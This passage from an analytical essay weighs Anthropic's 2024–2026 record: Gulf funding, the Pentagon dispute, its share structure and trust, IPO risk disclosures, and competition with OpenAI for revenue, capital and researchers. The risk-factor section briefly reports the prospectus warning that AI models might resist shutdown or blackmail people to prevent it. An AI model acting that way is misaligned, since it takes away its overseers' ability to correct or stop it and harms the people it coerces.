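Amodei made the opposite choice about money from the Persian Gulf. In 2024, Anthropic refused to let Saudi investors buy a stake that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling. In July 2025, Wired published extracts from a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had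 $100 billion or more to invest, and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and an Abu Dhabi fund helped lead a funding round the following February.

Here Amodei comes very close to making the convergence claim about himself. He did distinguish between taking passive investment, which he accepted, and building the largest data centres in the Gulf, which he still opposed because it would give authoritarian governments power over AI itself. In hindsight, his view that Anthropic needed the money is doubtful. By June 2026, the company had used up only about $9 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But he couldn't have known that a year earlier, and a large bank balance also reassures suppliers.

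In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company decided against a general release and gave access to a few dozen organisations that make or maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It also offered up to $100 million of free use.

Only Anthropic could estimate what it would have earned by selling the model to everyone. The restriction also had commercial advantages. It introduced large technology companies to Anthropic's best model, attracted enormous attention, and meant the company didn't have to find enough computing power to serve the public. Anthropic kept using the model itself, so its research didn't have to slow down even though it gave up sales.

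### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. The department later insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

The exceptions were narrow. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei said that current AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, but he didn't rule out such weapons permanently and offered to help with research on them. He supported using AI for foreign intelligence but objected to using it for domestic surveillance, because it can assemble scattered records, many of them legal to buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

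Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it didn't give way, so the company knew much of what would follow if it refused. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced the designation, which restricts military contractors' use of Anthropic's products. Officials had previously used such measures against companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said its contract contained similar limits, although it had accepted the "lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected.

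Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts have disagreed:

- In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation before her. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other one.
- On 27 August, the California court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.
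- On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. It accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk.
- On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Anthropic's executives told the courts in March that the designation could reduce its 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. They were asking for an urgent order, which gave them a reason to emphasise the high end. The contract itself was worth less than 2% of the company's run-rate revenue.

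Anthropic's refusal also quickly brought it publicity and new users. On 28 February, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT, and Anthropic reported record sign-ups. Some of that rise had begun earlier in the month, after the company mocked advertising in chatbots during the Super Bowl, and new users of a free app bring in much less revenue than business customers do. The publicity was valuable, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on it when it refused, whereas the government had already told the company what the penalty would be.

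Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence in its history against the convergence claim. The company kept a specific promise despite an explicit threat and a competitor ready to take the work. It is less clear that the refusal protected anyone, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. Hart and Zingales's clean firm has the same problem when a dirty rival can serve all its customers.

### Who controls the company

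Anthropic describes its governance as "novel" on the first page of its prospectus. The company has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
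| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' single Class F share decides the three of seven board seats that are filled by general vote. The trust elects the other four directors, although one of them needs an additional approval, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Public shareholders can lose every vote even if they all agree. Their votes matter mainly when the founders are divided. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

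The founders did not have this power before. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company designed the share to insulate them from outside shareholders. Each founder has one vote on how to cast the share, so Amodei can't use it alone. The power lasts until the number of founders at Anthropic has been below three for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without payment, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the minority of directors, and the trust would keep its majority. Directors would also begin to serve overlapping three-year terms, a traditional defence against takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

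The trust is weaker than its four board seats suggest. It can't dismiss the chief executive or control strategy or daily management, so it has to act through the directors it picks. It also lacked a board majority for part of 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that one of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May and that his seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, and Amodei could break a tie in most cases.

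Shareholders may also be able to overrule the trust. In 2023, Anthropic described a "failsafe" that allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders to change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Mowshowitz concludes that, under the new share structure, the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support but not alone. Employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

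Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's employees used in 2023, when they threatened to leave. That makes a sudden collapse of authority less likely, but it also means the trust can't reliably stop the founders and staff if they agree on a reckless course. The employees with the most votes will have promised to give away much of their personal gain, which helps, but people can be overconfident about a technology without expecting to get rich from it.

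The trustees choose their own successors. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, they were the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, the best-known AI safety researcher among the original trustees, left in 2024.

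Anthropic's rules are looser than OpenAI's in one respect. California's agreement with OpenAI requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, while Anthropic's directors must still weigh the mission against shareholders' returns. OpenAI accepted the stricter rule only after two attorneys general intervened, and no official has bargained with Anthropic in the same way.

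Suppliers have a different kind of influence. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom and three other companies bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering. Their contracts also determine when Anthropic can draw more financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If it does, turning away customers could reduce Anthropic's access to capital as well as its income. Zinner cautions that nothing so far shows a supplier using these rights to pressure Anthropic.

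### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors that its governance could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company also said it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. These statements permit restraint without requiring it, and they would help the company defend itself if shareholders sued over a costly decision to wait.

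Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the company's public benefit status might lead investors to mark them down. Anthropic had estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and it sold them for $83, according to Anthropic (2026). Investors may have thought the company's principles harmless, or they may have expected it to set them aside if they became expensive, and the price doesn't show which.

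Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to prevent it. It also listed its dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation as risks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

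Lawyers write this part of a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, and many firms list every danger they can think of. The length is therefore weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. Mowshowitz, who read the relevant parts closely, thought the filing played down the dangers. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary, and understated Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

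Anthropic believes it must use its models to help build their successors if it is to keep up with rivals. But in its IPO filing, it told investors that this automated research could move faster than "our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". A flaw in one model could pass to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability might outpace safety.

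That description seems fair. Anthropic argues elsewhere in the filing that capability and safety reinforce each other, which may well be true of much ordinary product work. Here, though, it identifies a case where the two could conflict and says its business depends on going ahead. In his November essay, Amodei responds by asking for laws that would impose speed limits on everyone.

### The case against Anthropic

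Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word, and their best example is its stance in 2022. It held back a chatbot that year to avoid speeding up AI, but in March 2024 it announced that its new model, Claude 3 Opus, outperformed its rivals on most common tests. Some people who had talked to Amodei in the early years said he had given them the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier. The company never published a firm promise to that effect, so "broken promise" is too strong for this case, but it had published its reasons for restraint and later acted against them. The pause commitment it removed in February 2026, however, was an explicit promise.

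Other complaints concern ordinary corporate conduct. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and it released them from those terms after the practice became public. In 2025, it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion because it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. According to AllMind, Anthropic paid a $450 million instalment in August 2026. It most likely downloaded the books because it was in a hurry for training data, and its mission did not prevent it from doing so.

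Anthropic's lobbying has been mixed. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have let the state act against a developer's inadequate safety plan before any disaster. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of that power and rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

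Anthropic's prospectus weakens the case the company made then. IBTimes Australia, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic told investors the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure. Liability does little to deter a company that couldn't pay for the harm, which is the judgment-proof problem Trout describes.

Since then, Anthropic has generally supported regulation more than its competitors have. In 2025, it opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI and endorsed a California law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks. In February 2026, it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards. Hermle would point out that Anthropic was already doing most of what the California law requires. Even so, a company that cared only about profit would have found it easier to join the industry's campaign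 against state laws.

Critics also cite resignations, including Mrinank Sharma's and, in September 2026, Jacob Coxon's. People who leave a fast-growing company often give up a lot of money, so their doubts deserve more weight than an outsider's. But the resignations alone don't show how many colleagues shared those doubts. Some prominent researchers, such as Jan Leike, have also joined Anthropic because of safety.

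The most serious charge against Anthropic is that it speeds up the race it warns about. In February 2025 it released Claude Code, a tool that lets its models write and run software with little supervision, and OpenAI and Google launched similar tools within months. Developers also need such tools to automate AI research. Anthropic's competitors would surely have built them eventually, but they had more reason to hurry once Anthropic was winning their customers.

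In Jensen and colleagues' model, the benefits are likely to make up for this only if Anthropic is much more careful than its competitors, and nobody has measured the difference.

Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that there is "a real tension", since being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but "also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has made many mistakes. In its defence, he says it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also says it influences other companies through hiring. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

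The record supports Amodei on revenue. Anthropic lost revenue over both its Chinese-owned customers and the Pentagon, and in both cases it could have kept the business by doing nothing or giving in. The evidence that it has given up its lead is thinner. The clearest example is the chatbot it held back from release in 2022, when it had few customers to disappoint. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders can't easily hold the company to that promise, because its leaders would make the judgement themselves.

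### Safety or coding tools

A simpler explanation for Anthropic's success is that it made the best tools for programmers and concentrated on business customers. By September 2026, more than 1,900 customers had each paid it at least $1 million over the previous year. On this view, Anthropic could afford to keep its principles because it had a good product that sold well.

Amodei's answer, Semafor reported, is that safety work itself helps sell the models. If customers mainly want a careful supplier, they should stay when Anthropic's models fall behind, whereas some should leave or spend less if what they mainly want is the most useful model.

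Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI did better. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful in practice than its rivals', along with customers' problems with data retention and possibly a seasonal dip. The company's reputation for safety, which had been in the news all year because of the Pentagon, had suffered no comparable setback. He expected growth to recover because Anthropic had since released a better model, Claude Opus 5.5.

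One quarter is not much evidence, and revenue was still rising by about 45% in three months, but the quarter fits the coding explanation better. The way customers buy the models also fits it better. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing models, so many customers could switch without changing supplier.

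The two explanations overlap, because a model that reliably does what a programmer asks is both safer and more useful. But the safety measures that cost Anthropic most, such as turning away customers or keeping a model off the market, don't make its models better at writing code, and customers don't appear to pay extra for them.

The cause of Anthropic's growth matters more for other developers than for Anthropic. Whatever the cause, the growth disproves the claim that a company with costly principles must fail. But if the cause was mainly Anthropic's coding tools, a second safety-focused developer couldn't expect the same result just from having the same principles. It would also need a product that customers prefer to all others, and few companies manage to make one.

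### The four tests

Anthropic easily passes both tests of the elimination claim. It remains a separate company run by its founders, and in October 2026 Mowshowitz considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. This could change quickly. The company returned to an operating loss in the third quarter after spending $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and its commitments run for years.

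Anthropic also passes the test of control, at least on paper. Investors can't choose most of the board, and the stock market listing strengthened the founders' position. But control has moved towards the founders as well as the trust, so the arrangement protects the mission only as long as the founders still believe in it.

Anthropic's record on costly commitments is mixed. It has been willing to lose customers, as it did with Chinese-owned companies and the Pentagon, but much less willing to risk its place at the frontier. It took Gulf money to stay there, dropped its promise to pause, and kept using Mythos Preview internally while withholding it from the public. Its one clear decision to fall behind came in 2022, before Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in it.

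The convergence claim therefore looks wrong about whom Anthropic will serve but largely right about how fast it will develop models. A developer that turns down a contract loses some income, which it can replace elsewhere. A developer that stops training new models may never catch up, and Anthropic's leaders believe they would then lose their influence over how safely other developers work. That belief gives them a principled reason to choose the same speed as a company interested only in profit.

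## Where money and staff have gone

The belief that a developer must keep pace to keep its influence depends on the argument's second premise, that investors, suppliers and researchers favour whichever developer grows fastest. For money, this can be checked against Anthropic's listing documents and the figures OpenAI gives its investors, but the evidence on staff is patchier.

### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

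OpenAI earned $13.1 billion in 2025, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026). Anthropic earned nearly $4.6 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In December 2025, Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic would quite likely pass OpenAI within a year. Anthropic did so in two quarters, and Fortune (2026) later called his prediction prophetic.

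| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's operating result | OpenAI's operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | $5.7bn | A loss | $9.3bn loss |
| Second | $11.6bn | $6.7bn | $1.0bn profit | $12.3bn loss |
| Third | $17.0bn | $10.0bn | $0.6bn loss | About $13.5bn loss |

The figures for OpenAI's first two quarters come from Outlook Business' *OpenAI Trails Anthropic In Q2 Revenue As Growth Slows And Losses Deepen*, which attributes Anthropic's rise to its coding product and OpenAI's trouble to slower growth at ChatGPT. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* gives an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. According to Interfax-Ukraine's report on OpenAI's November funding round, that figure excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, which the table adds.

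Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of this came from a rise in the value of its convertible notes, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. They become more valuable when Anthropic's valuation rises, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss.

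Investors' money moved in the same direction as revenue, though with a lag.

| 2026 | Anthropic raised | OpenAI raised |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | $30bn at a valuation of $380bn | $122bn at $852bn |
| May | $65bn at $965bn | Nothing |
| November | About $105bn at roughly $1.5tn | $11bn at $1.25tn, with more to follow |

Anthropic's November figure includes the suppliers' purchase of non-voting shares. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the whole sale at more than $107 billion, including about $2 billion that went to the founders for their own shares. The stock closed 17% above its offer price on the first day. OpenAI had meanwhile lowered its target from at least $30 billion to $15–20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

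By November, capital was going to the faster-growing developer, which fits the second premise, but that developer, Anthropic, also had the more expensive principles. The second premise can be true and the conclusion still false, because the conclusion also depends on the third premise, that safety slows growth. Any slowing in Anthropic's case was too small to stop it from overtaking a company that had almost three times its revenue a year earlier.

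The figures from early 2026 fit the premise less well. Investors promised OpenAI four times as much as Anthropic just before a quarter in which OpenAI grew by 18% and Anthropic by about 145%. OpenAI was still the larger company and had the better-known product. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion, and $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI what it spends the money on, so they had reasons to invest besides growth.

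### How the two companies count revenue

The run-rate figures in most headlines overstate what fast-growing companies earn. Anthropic began 2026 with a run rate of about $10 billion but had earned less than half that in 2025. It calculates the figure by scaling up the latest 28 days of usage charges and the latest month of subscriptions to a full year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It reported a run rate of $81 billion for the end of October, while its third-quarter revenue would come to $68 billion over a full year. A run rate is a reasonable guide to next year's revenue if customers keep spending, but it is little help in judging how much money a company has.

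The companies also treat sales through partners differently. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $16, Anthropic counts $100 of revenue and $16 of expenses. OpenAI leaves its partners' sales out of its revenue figure. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $70 billion, and two weeks later that it was $50 billion. OpenAI's investors got the higher number by trying to count revenue as Anthropic does, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*.

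Anthropic's run rate at the end of September was about $71 billion, so the two companies were almost level by Anthropic's method. If partners' sales made up the same share of OpenAI's business all year, its quarterly revenue would rise to about $9.4 billion in the second quarter and $14 billion in the third. Anthropic would still have overtaken it in the second quarter, but by $2 billion instead of $5 billion.

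With the same correction, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar valuations relative to revenue in November. Without it, investors valued OpenAI at about 31 times its third-quarter revenue scaled up to a year, and Anthropic at 22 times at the offer price, although both had grown by nearly half in the quarter. Counting OpenAI's sales in Anthropic's way lowers its multiple to 22 as well. Anthropic's unusual governance doesn't seem to have lowered or raised its valuation.

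Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's earliest backers, thinks revenue is the wrong measure. In an interview quoted by Asianet Newsable (2026), he argued that the number of tokens (fragments of text that models read and write) a company processes is a better indicator of long-term leadership, and that OpenAI is gaining share because it charges less. Lower prices may well win customers who stay. But OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar it earned, so its growth in tokens depends on investors' willingness to fund it, which is what the measure is supposed to predict.

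### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft now bring in almost half of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) quotes the share filing's description of them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". The three companies can see Anthropic's prices, and they could steer customers to their own models.

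The cloud companies may also be taking a bigger cut. Reuters estimated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's services they sold in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to all its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, while cloud companies sold about $7.8 billion of its services. If all of that increase went to the cloud companies, they kept at least 35 cents per dollar. Some of it probably went to other partners, which would make their share lower. Still, a rising fee is what one would expect if the cloud companies have leverage without votes, as Hermle describes.

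Their shareholdings are harder to determine. Bloomberg calculated that Amazon owned roughly 9% of Anthropic, counting shares that staff and others may yet receive, and that Amazon's notes could convert into another 11%. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* gives nearly 15% for Amazon and about 13% for Google, counting only shares that already exist. Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon at 12% and Google at 14.99%, but Amazon and Google can each waive their own cap.

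OpenAI also depends on cloud companies. It has long relied on Microsoft, and it has agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's chips. Working at the frontier therefore requires depending on cloud companies, however much a developer cares about safety.

The second premise also leaves out suppliers' interest in keeping several developers in business. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and two much smaller developers discussed below. A chipmaker with one enormous customer would have to accept that customer's terms, and a cloud company that competes with Google has good reason to want a strong alternative to Google's models. These incentives count against the elimination claim, but they only help developers that buy a lot of chips. A developer that decided to stop scaling up would be of little use to Nvidia.

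Anthropic's purchase commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. The amount due that year is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and salaries are extra. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that the company can pay easily if its growth continues, but could struggle if demand for products such as Claude Code is close to its limit.

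On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company's stronger finances strengthened its resolve. The $131.7 billion Anthropic held in June and the $105 billion from the listing would together cover next year's computing bill about three times over, so it could afford a delay of several months. A long pause would be much harder, because Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due by the end of 2030.

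### Developers that raised money without revenue

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. SSI planned to make a safe superintelligence its first and only product, so that commercial pressure could not rush the work. Two years later, it had no product or revenue but was valued at $32 billion, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia had just invested in SSI, which said the investment would multiply its computing power tenfold within a year. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that by August 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion and might be close to showing a product.

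SSI is the clearest example of a developer that has raised money without growing. Sutskever has argued that it has more computing power for research than one would think, since it doesn't need any to serve customers. Still, SSI has raised less in two years than Anthropic spent on computing in the first six months of 2026. Sutskever's fame attracted enough money for a serious research laboratory, but nobody outside SSI can tell whether it is near the frontier.

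SSI has also become less firm about its plan to release nothing before superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that he now saw more value in introducing the public to powerful AI gradually, and that SSI might release something earlier, which would bring it closer to its rivals' practice. He argued that people can't prepare for something they have never seen. That is a reasonable argument whatever SSI's investors want, and OpenAI has long given a similar one for its own releases.

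Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 and raised $2 billion within months, before it had a product. The company is a public benefit corporation but does not present safety as its main purpose. In January 2026, while it was seeking funding at a $50 billion valuation, Murati dismissed a co-founder, Barret Zoph, and two researchers resigned during the meeting where she announced it. OpenAI hired all three. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reported that some investors were "rattled".

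Investors remained interested in Thinking Machines Lab despite their concerns. In September the company was discussing a round of $5 billion to $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. Nikita Statsenko (2026) of the Russian business site RB.RU reported that in November it was still preparing to raise $5 billion, now at a valuation of $40 billion, though a third of its team had left.

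These investors are surely betting on future growth, as a defender of the premise could point out. But if any investment counts as a bet on growth, we can no longer use the premise to predict which developers will run out of money. It is more useful to say that a developer can use its reputation and a supplier's backing to fund a few years without sales, at perhaps a twentieth of the leaders' scale. Neither company has reached the end of those years, so what happens then is unknown.

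### What nonprofits can afford

Nonprofits work with far less money. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern deep learning, launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is designing an AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own, partly to check the actions of other AI systems. The Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, publishes its models along with their training data and code. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the institute $152 million over five years, a very large award for academic computing.

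Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Mowshowitz quotes. The 2026 spending works out to at least $40 million a day. At that rate, LawZero's launch money would last about 18 hours and the Allen Institute's five-year award less than four days.

Daily spending exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it includes what Anthropic spends on serving customers and running experiments, as well as on training new models. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. The Allen Institute's whole award would pay for about 15% of a $1 billion run. Cheaper methods exist. DeepSeek said in late 2024 that the final training run of a strong model cost under $6 million,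 but that figure excluded the earlier research and failed attempts, which a newcomer would also have to pay for.

EleutherAI stopped competing to build the largest models and survived as a nonprofit. It began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server. In early 2022 it released a model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), one of the largest that anyone could download at the time. A cloud company had lent it the hardware. EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in 2023 and turned mostly to studying how models work and how to evaluate them, partly because others were by then releasing large models.

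The elimination claim is right about nonprofits if survival means staying at the frontier, since none of them trains models that compete with Claude or ChatGPT. But a safety mission that doesn't require the best model can last on a small budget. The Allen Institute and EleutherAI were useful because they published what companies keep secret, and LawZero's system could in principle check other developers' models without matching all their capabilities.

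### Who stays and who moves

The venture capital firm SignalFire tracks careers through public profiles. Its 2025 *State of Talent Report* found that 80% of new employees at Anthropic were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

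The retention figures are weak evidence that a safety mission attracts staff, although commentators often cite these numbers as proof. DeepMind did almost as well as Anthropic after a decade as part of Google. DeepMind has also required some of its British staff to wait up to a year before joining a competitor, which California doesn't allow. The figures cover people who joined in 2023 or earlier, when Anthropic was small. People who choose a small company for its purpose may be unusually loyal, and it is far from certain that the 5,300 employees Anthropic had by September 2026 are as loyal.

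The ratios for moves between companies are more striking, but they depend on company size and timing. OpenAI and DeepMind were both larger than Anthropic, so they had more engineers to lose. If OpenAI had three times as many and the ratio is a simple count of moves, each OpenAI engineer was about 2.7 times as likely to switch as each Anthropic engineer, which is still a clear preference. Anthropic was also growing quickly, and a company that is hiring will gain people from its competitors whatever its mission.

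All this describes the period before Meta began spending heavily on staff.

### Meta's offers

In mid-2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began recruiting a team to build superintelligence. Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that the money was not all paid upfront. Of the first eleven outside recruits Zuckerberg announced, seven came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

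Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast that summer that Meta had approached Anthropic's staff too, and that many had turned it down, some without talking to Zuckerberg. Anthropic refused to make counter-offers to individuals. Amodei thought it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg had happened to choose them.

Seven against one is weak evidence because the numbers are tiny and OpenAI was the bigger target. Thinking Machines is a better test of the role of mission. Wired reported in July 2025 that Meta had approached more than a dozen people there, that most of the offers were worth between $200 million and $500 million over four years, and that nobody had accepted. So people at a company with no particular commitment to safety refused even larger sums. They may have liked their colleagues, disliked Meta or expected their own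 shares to be worth more. One co-founder did leave for Meta that autumn, and several others went to OpenAI the following January.

Money didn't hold everyone it attracted, either. At least two of Meta's recruits from OpenAI went back within about a month.

Staying at Anthropic turned out to pay very well. The company's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to about $1.5 trillion at the listing. An employee who held $20 million of stock at the earlier valuation had about $164 million fourteen months later, ignoring dilution from new shares. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* estimates that some 2,800 employees, more than half the workforce, held at least $1 million of vested shares. Nobody who refused Meta in July 2025 could be sure of this, but investors were already competing to buy in. Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition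 Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, reported that Anthropic sought $5 billion that summer and raised $13 billion.

### Safety researchers who left

Mission should matter most to safety researchers, and many of them left OpenAI in 2024. In August of that year, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting there, told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on long-term AGI safety remained. Some of those who left, including Leike, went to Anthropic, and others went to nonprofits, universities or government.

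Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI is some of the best evidence that principle can outweigh money. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI said only later that it would not take the shares.

John Schulman's career is harder to interpret. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He left after about six months to join Thinking Machines, so he counts as a gain for Anthropic in 2024 and a loss in 2025. Anthropic has since lost safety researchers who were unhappy with it, including Sharma and Coxon.

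These departures can widen the differences between companies. If the people who worry most about safety leave one developer for another, the developer they leave has fewer staff to object to a hasty release. Amodei sees a benefit in asking recruits to tell the companies they rejected why they chose Anthropic, but this loss of staff partly offsets it. His method works only if those companies want the recruits badly and believe their explanation, and a recruit loses nothing by giving an admirable reason instead of a financial one. Amodei has not named a company or a practice that changed as a result.

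### What people give up for a good employer

Experiments can separate the effect of an employer's principles on applicants from the effect of its share price, because the researcher controls what applicants know. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Vanessa Burbano (2016) hired people for short jobs on two online marketplaces and told a random subset of them about the employer's social responsibility. Those who were told asked for less pay for the same work. The best performers lowered their pay demands the most, which is encouraging for a developer that needs exceptional staff.

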